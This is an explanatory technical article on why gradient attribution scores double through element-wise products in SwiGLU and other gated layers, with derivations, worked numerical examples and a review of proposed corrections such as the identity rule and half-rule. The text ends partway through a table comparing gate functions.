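# Gradient attribution through element-wise products: SwiGLU and other gated layers

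## What is a SwiGLU layer, and how do gradients explain a model's output?

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output on one input. The output might be the score, or logit, that a language model gives to a candidate next word. The method then assigns each input word, or each internal component, a number for how much it contributed to that logit. These numbers come from derivatives, which the software for training networks already computes, so an explanation can require as little as one forward and one backward pass through the network.

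These methods first succeeded on image classifiers whose operations behave locally like straight lines. Most current language models contain a different kind of layer, SwiGLU, which computes two quantities from the same input and multiplies them. Under the product rule of calculus, the input is credited once for each factor, so the scores can add up to twice the layer's output. Researchers have proposed several corrections but disagree about how to divide the credit.

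### The layer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, holds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector $x$ on its own. In the older design a feed-forward layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix, applies a simple function $\phi$ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

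$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_D\,\phi(W_U x)$$

The original transformer used ReLU for $\phi$, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, a smoothed relative, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts. SwiGLU adds a third matrix and a multiplication:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = W_D\,[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_G x)\odot(W_U x)\,], \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

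The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate branch is the factor that passes through SiLU, the up branch is the factor that stays linear, and the gated product is the result of multiplying them. Each entry of that product is one neuron. If its gate value is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever the value of the up branch. If the gate's input is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it, and the neuron is close to a product of two linear functions of $x$. Doubling $x$ therefore roughly quadruples the neuron's output, whereas doubling the input of a ReLU neuron without a bias only doubles its output.

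Dauphin and colleagues invented the gated linear unit for convolutional language models, with a sigmoid on one factor. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put several versions of it into the transformer's feed-forward layer, and cut the layer's hidden width by a third so that its three matrices needed no more parameters or computation than the usual two. After 524,288 training steps, the ReLU model had a held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 1.677, and the GELU model 1.679. SwiGLU reached 1.636, and GEGLU, which has GELU in the gate, 1.633. A version that multiplies the outputs of two linear maps, with no activation function, reached 1.648. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the multiplication, and the gate's activation function adds a little more.

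Shazeer offered no explanation for the layer's performance and credited "divine benevolence". Queiruga has since proposed one in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*. The product gives the layer a quadratic term, and on function-reconstruction problems the error then falls with the cube of the parameter count, compared with the square for ordinary layers. If that is right, the product that makes the layer work well also causes the problems with its attributions.

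SwiGLU took a few years to become the default. In a test in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), it scored barely higher than GELU on an average of benchmarks, 42.95 against 42.79. The final model kept GELU because SwiGLU had looked slower to run, though the slowdown turned out to come from an awkward layer width. More recently, *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as SwiGLU models, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2.

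Newer models often use variants of SwiGLU. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a SwiGLU with clamping and an extra residual connection. DeepSeek (2026) clamped the up branch of DeepSeek-V4 to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate branch at 10, because outliers were destabilising training. Gemma uses GELU in the gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists an activation called SiTU-GLU. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that it softly caps both branches and nearly matches SwiGLU near zero. All of these variants still multiply two branches computed from the same input.

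Nemotron-3 is an exception because it uses squared ReLU and has no separate gate. *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted that architecture for comparability, found that SwiGLU lowered the training loss by about 1%, and recommended switching to SwiGLU. But squared ReLU is also a product, since it multiplies a ReLU's output by itself.

### Scores from derivatives

Write $f(x)$ for the output to explain. The simplest score is Input×Gradient:

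$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative measures how fast the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by $x_i$ gives how much the output would change if that rate held all the way from zero to $x_i$. A token enters a language model as a vector with thousands of entries, so its score is the sum of these products over all entries, which is the dot product of the vector and its gradient.

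An attribution has completeness if the scores, with bias terms where counted, add up to $f(x)$. A single ReLU neuron with two inputs shows when this works. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

at the point (3, 2), where the output is 5. The derivatives are 2 and −1, so the inputs score 6 and −2. That makes 4, and the missing 1 is the bias. FullGrad, the method of Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, credits biases by the same recipe as inputs:

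$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

Here that gives 6 − 2 + 1 = 5, which equals the output. At the point (0, 3) the neuron is off, every derivative is zero, and the total again equals the output.

The sum equals the output because the neuron is locally affine. Near any point off the kink, it is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so input times slope plus that constant gives the output. Srinivas and Fleuret proved the equation for ReLU networks of any depth. In a network without biases, scaling the input by a positive number $k$ scales the output by $k$ too, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives the sum of the Input×Gradient scores on the left and $f(x)$ on the right.

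*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) applies this to whole architectures. Locally affine functions are complete in the FullGrad sense, and composing or adding complete functions preserves completeness. This covers convolutions, pooling, batch normalisation at inference, ReLU and skip connections, which make up most of a classic image network. Mehri and colleagues attribute the success of gradient explanations on those networks to this property. That is plausible, though older image networks differ from transformers in many other ways. The operations they list as breaking completeness include attention, the division inside LayerNorm, curved activations such as GELU and SiLU, and gated products.

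Srinivas and Fleuret replace a curved activation $\sigma$ at the current point $z$ with its tangent line and call the leftover, $\sigma(z) - z\sigma'(z)$, an implicit bias. Adding the implicit biases to the input attributions makes the total equal the model's output by definition, but doesn't show which input each leftover came from.

Gradients have an older problem, saturation. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, so Input×Gradient gives $x$ nothing, and FullGrad assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in front. (The clamps in DeepSeek-V4 create flat stretches of this kind inside a SwiGLU layer.) Integrated Gradients instead averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often all zeros:

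$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

The slope is 1 for half the path from 0 to 2, so $x$ gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, even in networks with gated products, because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change in $f$. The method requires choosing a baseline and computing many gradients instead of one (Mehri and colleagues use 50 steps).

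Attribution scores can add up to the correct total and still rank the inputs oddly. Srinivas and Fleuret construct a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and to $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking flips even though the same formula applies at both points and both totals are correct.

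Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the other end. It takes the output's value as a stock of "relevance" and passes it backward, with a rule for each type of layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give this rule for a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

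Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to $z_j$, and the small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged. In LRP, completeness is called conservation, meaning that the relevances at every layer sum to the logit. This holds exactly only if all biases are zero, because biases absorb some of the relevance.

For the two-input neuron, the relevance of 5 splits into 6 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, and the bias absorbs 1. The two input scores are the same as those from Input×Gradient. This match holds throughout a ReLU network when $\epsilon$ is negligible, because an active neuron's $z_j$ cancels against its output. Arras and colleagues use this connection to implement LRP on transformers as a modified Input×Gradient, so a gradient correction and a new relevance rule are often equivalent.

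### Checking the scores by intervention

Activation patching measures a component's effect by changing its activation. For example, the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" differ only in the country. We run the model on both, then run it on the Italy prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the France prompt. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that component carries information about the country. This measures both the component's direct effect and its indirect effects through later layers. However, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that patching needs a separate forward pass for every component, which becomes impractical when the components are individual neurons.

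Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate. Let $m$ be the measured quantity (here, the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit), $a$ the component's activation on the prompt under repair, and $a^*$ its value from the other prompt. Then

$$\Delta m \approx (a^* - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give every value in this formula for all components. Setting $a^*$ to zero is equivalent to deleting the component, and the estimate becomes $-a\cdot\partial m/\partial a$, which is Input×Gradient with the sign reversed. Because the estimate is a linear approximation, it is reliable for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. For the saturated function above, the estimated effect of deleting $x$ is zero, but the output drops from 1 to 0.

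For scores on inputs, the usual checks of faithfulness are removal tests. They began with pixels in images, and researchers later carried them over to words and tokens. In a deletion test one ranks the inputs by score, removes them from the top down, and records how quickly the model's performance falls. Mehri and colleagues do this by covering parts of an image and tracking the classifier's accuracy. For text, DeYoung and colleagues defined a pair of measures in 2020. With $p$ the probability of the model's original answer and $T$ the top-scoring tokens,

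$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T \text{ alone})$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens hurts, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone nearly preserve the answer.

Jantsch and colleagues ran close equivalents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a SwiGLU model, replacing token vectors with zeros and tracking the probability of the correct next token. Their combined score is the result when only the top tokens stay minus the result when only the top tokens go, so higher is better:

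| Ranking of tokens | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (reading) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Input×Gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

On two of the three datasets, Input×Gradient is hardly better than shuffling the tokens. The gated product is one possible cause, but attention and normalisation also distort gradients in the same model, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

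Removal tests are flawed because a picture with holes or a sentence with zeroed words is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may be caused by the unfamiliar input. Retraining the model on damaged inputs avoids this problem, but the test then measures a different model. Arras and colleagues instead check whether a verb's grammatical subject gets high scores when the model chooses between singular and plural verb forms. This method works only where people already know the right answer.

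Deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency also don't measure completeness, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all three unchanged, but it changes the completeness error that Mehri and colleagues measure, which is the gap between the output and the sum of the scores.

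## Why does multiplying two branches double the attribution?

If each branch of a gated product is complete on its own, the attribution scores add up to twice the output, so the completeness error is as large as the output. It is hard to say whether the doubled scores are wrong, because they are right for small changes to the input.

### The product rule

Take a single neuron $f(x) = g(x)\,u(x)$, where $g$ is the value of the gate branch and $u$ the value of the up branch. Suppose that both are linear functions of the input without biases. (SiLU bends the gate branch, which shifts the factor of two.) Both branches are then complete:

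$$g = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}, \qquad u = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}$$

By the product rule, the derivative of $f$ has one term for each branch:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = u\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + g\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying by $x_i$ gives the Input×Gradient score, and adding the scores over all inputs gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = u\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + g\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i} = ug + gu = 2f$$

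The attribution through the gate branch alone equals the whole output, and so does the attribution through the up branch.

The doubling happens at the multiplication, before the backward pass reaches $x$. If we treat $g$ and $u$ as separate inputs, the score of $g$ is $g\cdot\partial f/\partial g = gu$, and the score of $u$ is the same. Each score correctly measures how much the neuron's output would drop if that branch alone were set to zero, since a zero in either branch makes the product zero. But both scores measure the loss of the same output, so their sum counts it twice and gives $2gu$ instead of $gu$.

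The attribution to a neuron's activation, taken after the multiplication, is not doubled in the neuron's own layer, because only the linear map $W_D$ follows it there. The doubling affects the attribution to the layer's input vector and, through it, to the tokens and the neurons of earlier layers.

*LibraGrad*, by Mehri and colleagues, states the general version in its first proposition. The two factors are vectors and can be any complete functions, so either branch could be a ReLU network of any depth. The branches can have biases, as long as the biases get scores too. Suppose the branches are $4x$ and $5x + 5$, with $x = 3$. The output is 12 × 20 = 240. The input scores 3 × (4 × 20 + 12 × 5) = 420 and the bias scores 5 × 12 = 60, for a total of 480, twice the output. Leaving out the bias score would give a ratio of 1.75 instead of two.

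*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for Mamba, an architecture that replaces the transformer's attention with a running state carried along the text. Each Mamba block multiplies the output of that state by a SiLU gate computed from the same input. If one treats the sigmoid in SiLU and the parameters of the state update as constants, the block becomes quadratic in its input, and the backward pass produces what the paper calls a "spurious doubling of relevance".

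### Two examples with numbers

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the simplest case. Their example comes from attention, where the model multiplies a query by a key and computes both from the same input $X$, but the arithmetic is the same for a gated neuron. Let $X = 3$, with a weight of 4 for the query and 5 for the key. The query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes all 180. The gradient estimate of that change is

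$$3 \times (4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5) = 3 \times 120 = 360$$

Each term in the bracket contributes 180. Edin and colleagues explain that each term accounts for a change in one factor while holding the other constant, whereas a real change to $X$ changes both factors at once.

A neuron with two inputs also shows how the credit splits between them. Let the gate branch be $2x_1 - x_2$ and the up branch be $x_1 + 3x_2$. At the point (2, 1), the gate value is 3, the up value is 5, and the output is 15.

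| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit through the gate branch | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| Credit through the up branch | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Input×Gradient (both branches) | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 13 | 2 | 15 |

The two branches distribute the same 15 very differently. In the gate branch, $x_2$ has a negative attribution, and in the up branch it matters more than $x_1$. Both divisions are complete, so we can't use completeness alone to choose between them.

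Multiplying out the brackets shows what Input×Gradient counts twice:

$$f = 2x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 - 3x_2^2 = 8 + 10 - 3$$

The 8 depends only on $x_1$ and counts twice toward its attribution. The −3 likewise counts twice toward the attribution of $x_2$. The 10 depends on both inputs and counts in full toward each. The attributions are therefore 16 + 10 = 26 for $x_1$ and 10 − 6 = 4 for $x_2$.

### Counting factors

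The scaling argument for ReLU networks without biases gives the same answer faster. Multiply the input of the neuron by a positive number $k$. Each linear branch grows by a factor of $k$, so the product grows by $k^2$:

$$f(kx) = k^2 f(x)$$

The same differentiation at $k = 1$ now makes the Input×Gradient scores add up to $2f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. A function that grows by $k^n$ is homogeneous of degree $n$, and Euler's theorem on such functions states that

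$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = n\,f(x)$$

The total attribution for a product of $n$ linear factors is therefore $n$ times the output. For example, the factors $x$, $x$ and $3x$ have a product of 24 at $x = 2$. The derivative $9x^2$ is 36, and multiplying it by the input 2 gives an attribution of 72, three times the product. Squared ReLU has degree 2, so attributions through the neurons in Nemotron-3 double even without a separate gate.

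*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies both the product rule and Euler's theorem to the gated layer of Llama 3.1. It freezes the sigmoid inside SiLU, treating it as a constant multiplier, so that the layer has degree 2. The attribution would then double every time a path through the model passes through a gated layer, so the paper halves the gradient at each one to prevent this.

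Euler's theorem only concerns the total. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result about each individual score. If $f$ has degree $n$, its gradient at a scaled-down input $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{n-1}$ times its gradient at $x$. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages these gradients as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and so

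$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\int_0^1 \alpha^{n-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\,x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a product of two linear branches, halving every Input×Gradient score gives exactly the Integrated Gradients scores and requires computing one gradient instead of dozens. In the two-input neuron, the scores 26 and 4 become 13 and 2. Hesse and colleagues focused mainly on degree 1, removing the biases from ordinary networks so that a single gradient would give the Integrated Gradients scores.

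*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which divides the output minus its value at the baseline among the inputs. With a zero baseline, this difference is the output itself, because a gated product without biases is zero at zero. With any other baseline the difference changes, and half the Input×Gradient total will generally not equal it.

In whole networks, measured attribution totals are badly wrong, but the gated product is only one of several causes. Mehri and colleagues measured the completeness error on 100 ImageNet pictures. For EVA2-S, an image transformer with SwiGLU layers, FullGrad's average error was 9.5, which fell to 0.0 when they corrected every incomplete operation in the backward pass. But the error was 11.4 for ViT-L, which has GELU layers and no gated product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested two Mamba models, one classifying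 film reviews and one classifying images, and found that the sum of the Input×Gradient scores was far from the output in both. Their corrections, which also cover SiLU and the state update, removed most of the error, and they attributed the rest to biases. Neither experiment isolates the multiplication, so neither confirms a factor of exactly two in a trained model.

### Small changes and full removal

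Whether the doubled score is an error depends on the size of the change it is supposed to predict. The following calculation is a derivation from the formulas above, not a published result. Reduce the input by a fraction $t$, from $x$ to $(1-t)x$. Each linear branch shrinks by a factor of $1-t$ and the product by $(1-t)^2$, so the output falls by

$$f - (1-t)^2 f = (2t - t^2)\,f$$

The gradient estimate of the same fall is $t$ times the sum of the Input×Gradient scores, or $2tf$.

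| Reduction of the input | Actual fall in output | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% ($t = 0.1$) | $0.19f$ | $0.20f$ |
| 50% ($t = 0.5$) | $0.75f$ | $1.00f$ |
| 100% ($t = 1$) | $1.00f$ | $2.00f$ |

If the input is cut by 10%, the gradient predicts the change almost correctly. Each branch loses a tenth of its value, so the product loses almost two tenths. A sensitivity of two is therefore correct for small changes, but extending that rate all the way to zero input doubles the attribution. As the input shrinks, each branch is multiplied by a smaller value of the other, and the rate falls steadily from $2f$ to zero. Its average over the whole path is $f$, so Integrated Gradients gets the total right.

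*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two questions with a pair of investments. One returns \$1.05 per dollar and the other returns \$10. An investor with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second should put the next dollar into the second, but the first produces \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the advice about the next dollar a local attribution and the breakdown of the total a global one. Because their example is linear, multiplying each rate by the amount invested turns the local attribution into the global one. Input×Gradient does the same multiplication for a gated neuron, but there the result is not a correct global attribution.

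The missing piece is the curvature of the product. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into a quadratic term and a remainder. With $\delta$ the change to the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the measured output $m$,

$$\Delta m = \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

For the neuron, with $m = f$ and $\delta = -tx$, the gradient term is $-2tf$, the quadratic term is $t^2f$, and the remainder is zero because a product of two linear functions has no terms above second order. For full removal ($t = 1$), the sum is $-2f + f = -f$, which is correct. Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the gradient estimate, and regard values near 1 as a sign that the estimate may be useless. For the neuron the score is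 $t/2$, so it never exceeds one half as the input is scaled down to zero.

Halving the gradient estimate corrects it exactly when a value is replaced with zero, but patching experiments usually replace the value with one from another prompt. The ratio of estimate to truth is then no longer two, and halving can make the estimate worse. In the example of Edin and colleagues, changing $X$ from 3 to 2 lowers the product from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The gradient estimate is 120, and halving it gives 60, which is further from the truth. If $X$ changes from 3 to −3, the product stays at 180, so the true change is zero, but the gradient estimate is 720.

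Halving the Input×Gradient scores can make them better or worse at predicting the effect of removing a single input. In the two-input neuron, setting only $x_1$ to zero changes the output from 15 to −3, a fall of 18, and the score is 26. Setting only $x_2$ to zero leaves 8, a fall of 7, and the score is 4. Halving moves the score for $x_1$ closer to the true fall, from 26 to 13, but moves the score for $x_2$ further away, from 4 to 2. Removing either input removes the whole cross term of 10, and each full score correctly includes all of it, so the error in the full scores comes only from the squared terms. A product such as $x_1x_2$ has no squared terms, so both full scores equal the output, which is also how much the output falls when either input alone is set to zero.

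No list of scores can satisfy both demands, because the separate falls of 18 and 7 add up to 25, but removing both inputs together loses only 15. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study, including Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and a basic form of LRP, can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. One number per input can't represent how the inputs interact. Requiring the scores to add up to $f$ makes them match the effect of removing everything at once. That is reasonable for dividing up an output, but less obviously so for finding which single component to switch off.

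In a complete model, the error of a patching estimate also depends on everything downstream. Zhang and Wang tried to correct neuron scores using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, but the error was above 750%, worse than with no correction. They didn't test the curvature of a gated product, but a correction that looks at one product in isolation could miss later effects in the same way. Large errors also occur in GPT-2, which has no gated feed-forward layers. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error in that model.

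## How does a SiLU gate change the factor of two?

The factor of two is exact only when both branches are linear. In SwiGLU, the gate branch passes through SiLU, which is nonlinear, so the attribution mass depends on SiLU's input. If that input is positive, the mass is slightly more than twice the neuron's output. If it is well below zero, the mass can vanish or have the opposite sign to the output.

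### The attribution mass of one neuron

Let $z$ be the gate's input and $u$ the value of the up branch, so that the neuron's output is $f = \mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u$. Both $z$ and $u$ are linear functions of the layer's input $x$, without biases. The credit through the up branch is still exactly $f$. The credit through the gate branch is $z\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(z)\,u$, and dividing it by $f$ gives

$$\frac{z\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(z)}{\mathrm{SiLU}(z)} = 1 + z\,(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(z))$$

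For a linear gate, the ratio of the Input×Gradient score to the gate's output would be 1. Mehri and colleagues prove in an appendix (Proposition 4) that SiLU is not complete. At $z = 1$, for example, SiLU is 0.731 but its Input×Gradient score is 0.928. The two agree only at zero and in the limit of large positive or negative inputs.

Mehri and colleagues add that multiplication tends to make such imbalances worse, but they don't work out the total for SwiGLU. It takes one more step, which is to add the 1 from the up branch:

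$$\frac{\text{attribution mass}}{f} = 2 + z\,(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(z))$$

The product therefore introduces its own factor of two and passes on the gate's error without increasing it. The table below is calculated from this formula, not taken from a published result.

| Gate input $z$ | SiLU($z$) | Slope of SiLU | Attribution mass ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −1.93 |
| −2.22 | −0.22 | −0.10 | 0 |
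| −2 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 (limit) |
| 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 1.05 | 2.07 |

For positive inputs the ratio stays between 2 and 2.28, so "double" is a fair description. At zero the ratio is undefined, since the output and the mass are both zero. It approaches 2 from either side because SiLU is approximately a straight line with slope one half close to zero, as the power series in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) shows with its first term, $z/2$.

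The slope of SiLU explains the negative half of the table. As $z$ decreases from zero, SiLU falls to its minimum of −0.28 at $z = -1.28$, then rises back toward zero. At the minimum its slope is zero, so the gate branch gets no credit and the total happens to be correct. Below $z = -1.28$ the slope is negative, so the gate branch gets credit of the opposite sign to the neuron's output. This credit cancels the up branch's credit at $z = -2.22$ and outweighs it below that point.

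The reversed sign is right for small changes. If $z = -4$ and the layer's input shrinks by 10%, the gate's input moves to −3.6, where SiLU is further from zero. The neuron's output grows in size by 20%, close to the 19% the gradient predicts, even though the up branch has shrunk.

The neurons with the worst ratios have small outputs. In their paper on Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write the error of SiLU as a leftover term, which for a SwiGLU neuron gives

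$$\text{attribution mass} = 2f + u\,z^2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}'(z)$$

The sigmoid has the same slope at $-z$ as at $z$, so the leftover is also the same. It is $0.28u$ at both $z = -4$ and $z = 4$. But the output is $3.93u$ at 4 and only $-0.07u$ at −4, so the leftover changes the ratio from 2 to about 2.07 at 4 and to about −1.93 at −4. The size of the leftover is never more than about $0.44|u|$.

That is reassuring for a single neuron but less so for a layer, where outputs of opposite sign partly cancel. Suppose one neuron with $z = 4$ adds 3 to a logit and another with $z = -2$ subtracts 2. Together they contribute 1, but their attribution mass is 3 × 2.07 − 2 × 0.24, or about 5.7, whereas exact doubling would give 2. The ratio for a whole layer can therefore lie far outside the range in the table.

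How often gate inputs in trained models fall in the left half of the table is mostly an open question, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) provides one relevant measurement. It tests an assumption from earlier work that SiLU behaves almost like the identity function on "spike" tokens, which trigger unusually large activations. It compares the vector of gate inputs with SiLU's output vector, averaged over the first tokens of random sequences. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. LLaMA-2-7B comes close, with 0.97 and 0.81. Llama-3.2-1B has 0.86 and 0.62, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 0.23 and 0.16. SiLU keeps at least half of every positive entry, so a length ratio of 0.16 is possible only if most of the input vector's length is in negative entries. These measurements cover unusual tokens in one layer, and ordinary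 text may give different results.

### The identity rule

LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which is the identity rule. Arras and colleagues prove that a gradient can do the same. They write the activation function $g$ as

$$g(z) = z\cdot\left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]$$

and treat the bracket as a constant in the backward pass. The forward pass doesn't change. The derivative becomes $g(z)/z$, and multiplying it by $z$ gives back $g(z)$, so the function is now complete. At $z = 0$ the bracket is undefined, but the functions they consider, such as SiLU and GELU, output zero there. They can set the derivative to zero at that point, since there is no relevance to pass on.

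For SiLU, the bracket is the sigmoid. Freezing the sigmoid, as Mehri and colleagues do, therefore implements the identity rule without division. LXT, a software toolbox for LRP on transformers, instead replaces SiLU's derivative with SiLU($z$)/$z$ and adds $10^{-10}$ to the denominator, according to its documentation, *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*

In a SwiGLU neuron with a frozen sigmoid, the credit through the gate branch is exactly $f$ for every $z$, and the credit through the up branch was already $f$. The attribution mass is therefore $2f$, so the identity rule alone turns a variable error into a constant one. This is why it is paired with a second correction for the product, usually the half-rule, as in the work of Arora and colleagues. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which uses LRP coefficients for attribution patching, likewise lists one rule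 for SiLU and GELU and another for multiplicative gates.

The second correction doesn't work alone either. Halving both branches while keeping SiLU's true slope gives a ratio of $1 + z(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(z))/2$, which is 1.14 at $z = 1.28$ and −0.96 at $z = -4$. The method of Edin and colleagues changes three parts of the backward pass: the attention softmax, LayerNorm and the scaling of gradients at products. None of these changes concerns the activation function, so this error would remain in a SwiGLU layer.

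Jantsch and colleagues' Layer-wise Target Propagation carries the direction of the target word backward through a network with frozen activations. On the gate path it multiplies by the ratio of activation to pre-activation, SiLU($z$)/$z$, which again equals the sigmoid. The gate and up paths have weights that sum to 1, and the default of 0.5 each combines the identity rule with the half-rule for this layer. The gate path should also include the value of the up branch, which appears in the appendix but is missing from the shorter formula in the main text. Jantsch and colleagues describe the ratio as an approximation of the local gradient. The approximation is good for an open gate, but at $z = -4$ the ratio is 0.02 and the true slope is −0.05, so even the signs differ.

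*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also treats SiLU's sigmoid as a constant in the backward pass, but replaces it with $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. For ReLU, a similar softening lets units just below the threshold receive some signal. At $\tau = 1$, the SiLU version is the identity rule. Any other temperature breaks completeness. For example, with $\tau = 2$, a SwiGLU neuron at $z = -4$ would have an attribution mass 7.6 times its output.

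The two-input neuron from the linear case shows what the identity rule does to individual scores. Its gate branch was $2x_1 - x_2$ and its up branch $x_1 + 3x_2$, at the point (2, 1). With SiLU on the gate branch, the gate's input is 3, its value is 2.86, and the neuron's output is 14.29 instead of 15. These scores, too, are calculated from the formulas above:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
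| Input×Gradient, true slope of SiLU | 27.48 | 3.13 | 30.61 |
| Input×Gradient, identity rule | 24.77 | 3.81 | 28.58 |
| Identity rule, then halved | 12.38 | 1.91 | 14.29 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 13.03 | 1.26 | 14.29 |

For two linear branches, halving gave exactly the Integrated Gradients scores. With the SiLU gate, the scores in the last two rows have the same sum but are distributed differently. This is because Integrated Gradients accounts for the sigmoid falling from 0.95 to 0.5 as the input shrinks to zero, whereas the identity rule keeps it at 0.95.

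Freezing the sigmoid also leaves out part of the gate's effect. If $x_1$ alone is zero, the gate's input drops from 3 to −1, the sigmoid falls from 0.95 to 0.27, and the neuron outputs −0.81. The frozen neuron would output −2.86. Inputs that open or close the gate therefore get credit for their share of $z$ but not for changing the sigmoid. That seems a loss, since the purpose of a gate is to select what passes. But the sigmoid's true slope is a poor substitute, because it describes the sigmoid only near its current value.

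### Other gate functions

For any gate function $g$, the ratio of attribution mass to output is $1 + z\,g'(z)/g(z)$. The common choices differ mainly at negative inputs (again by calculation):

| Gate | Ratio | $z = -2$ | $z \to 0$ | $z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
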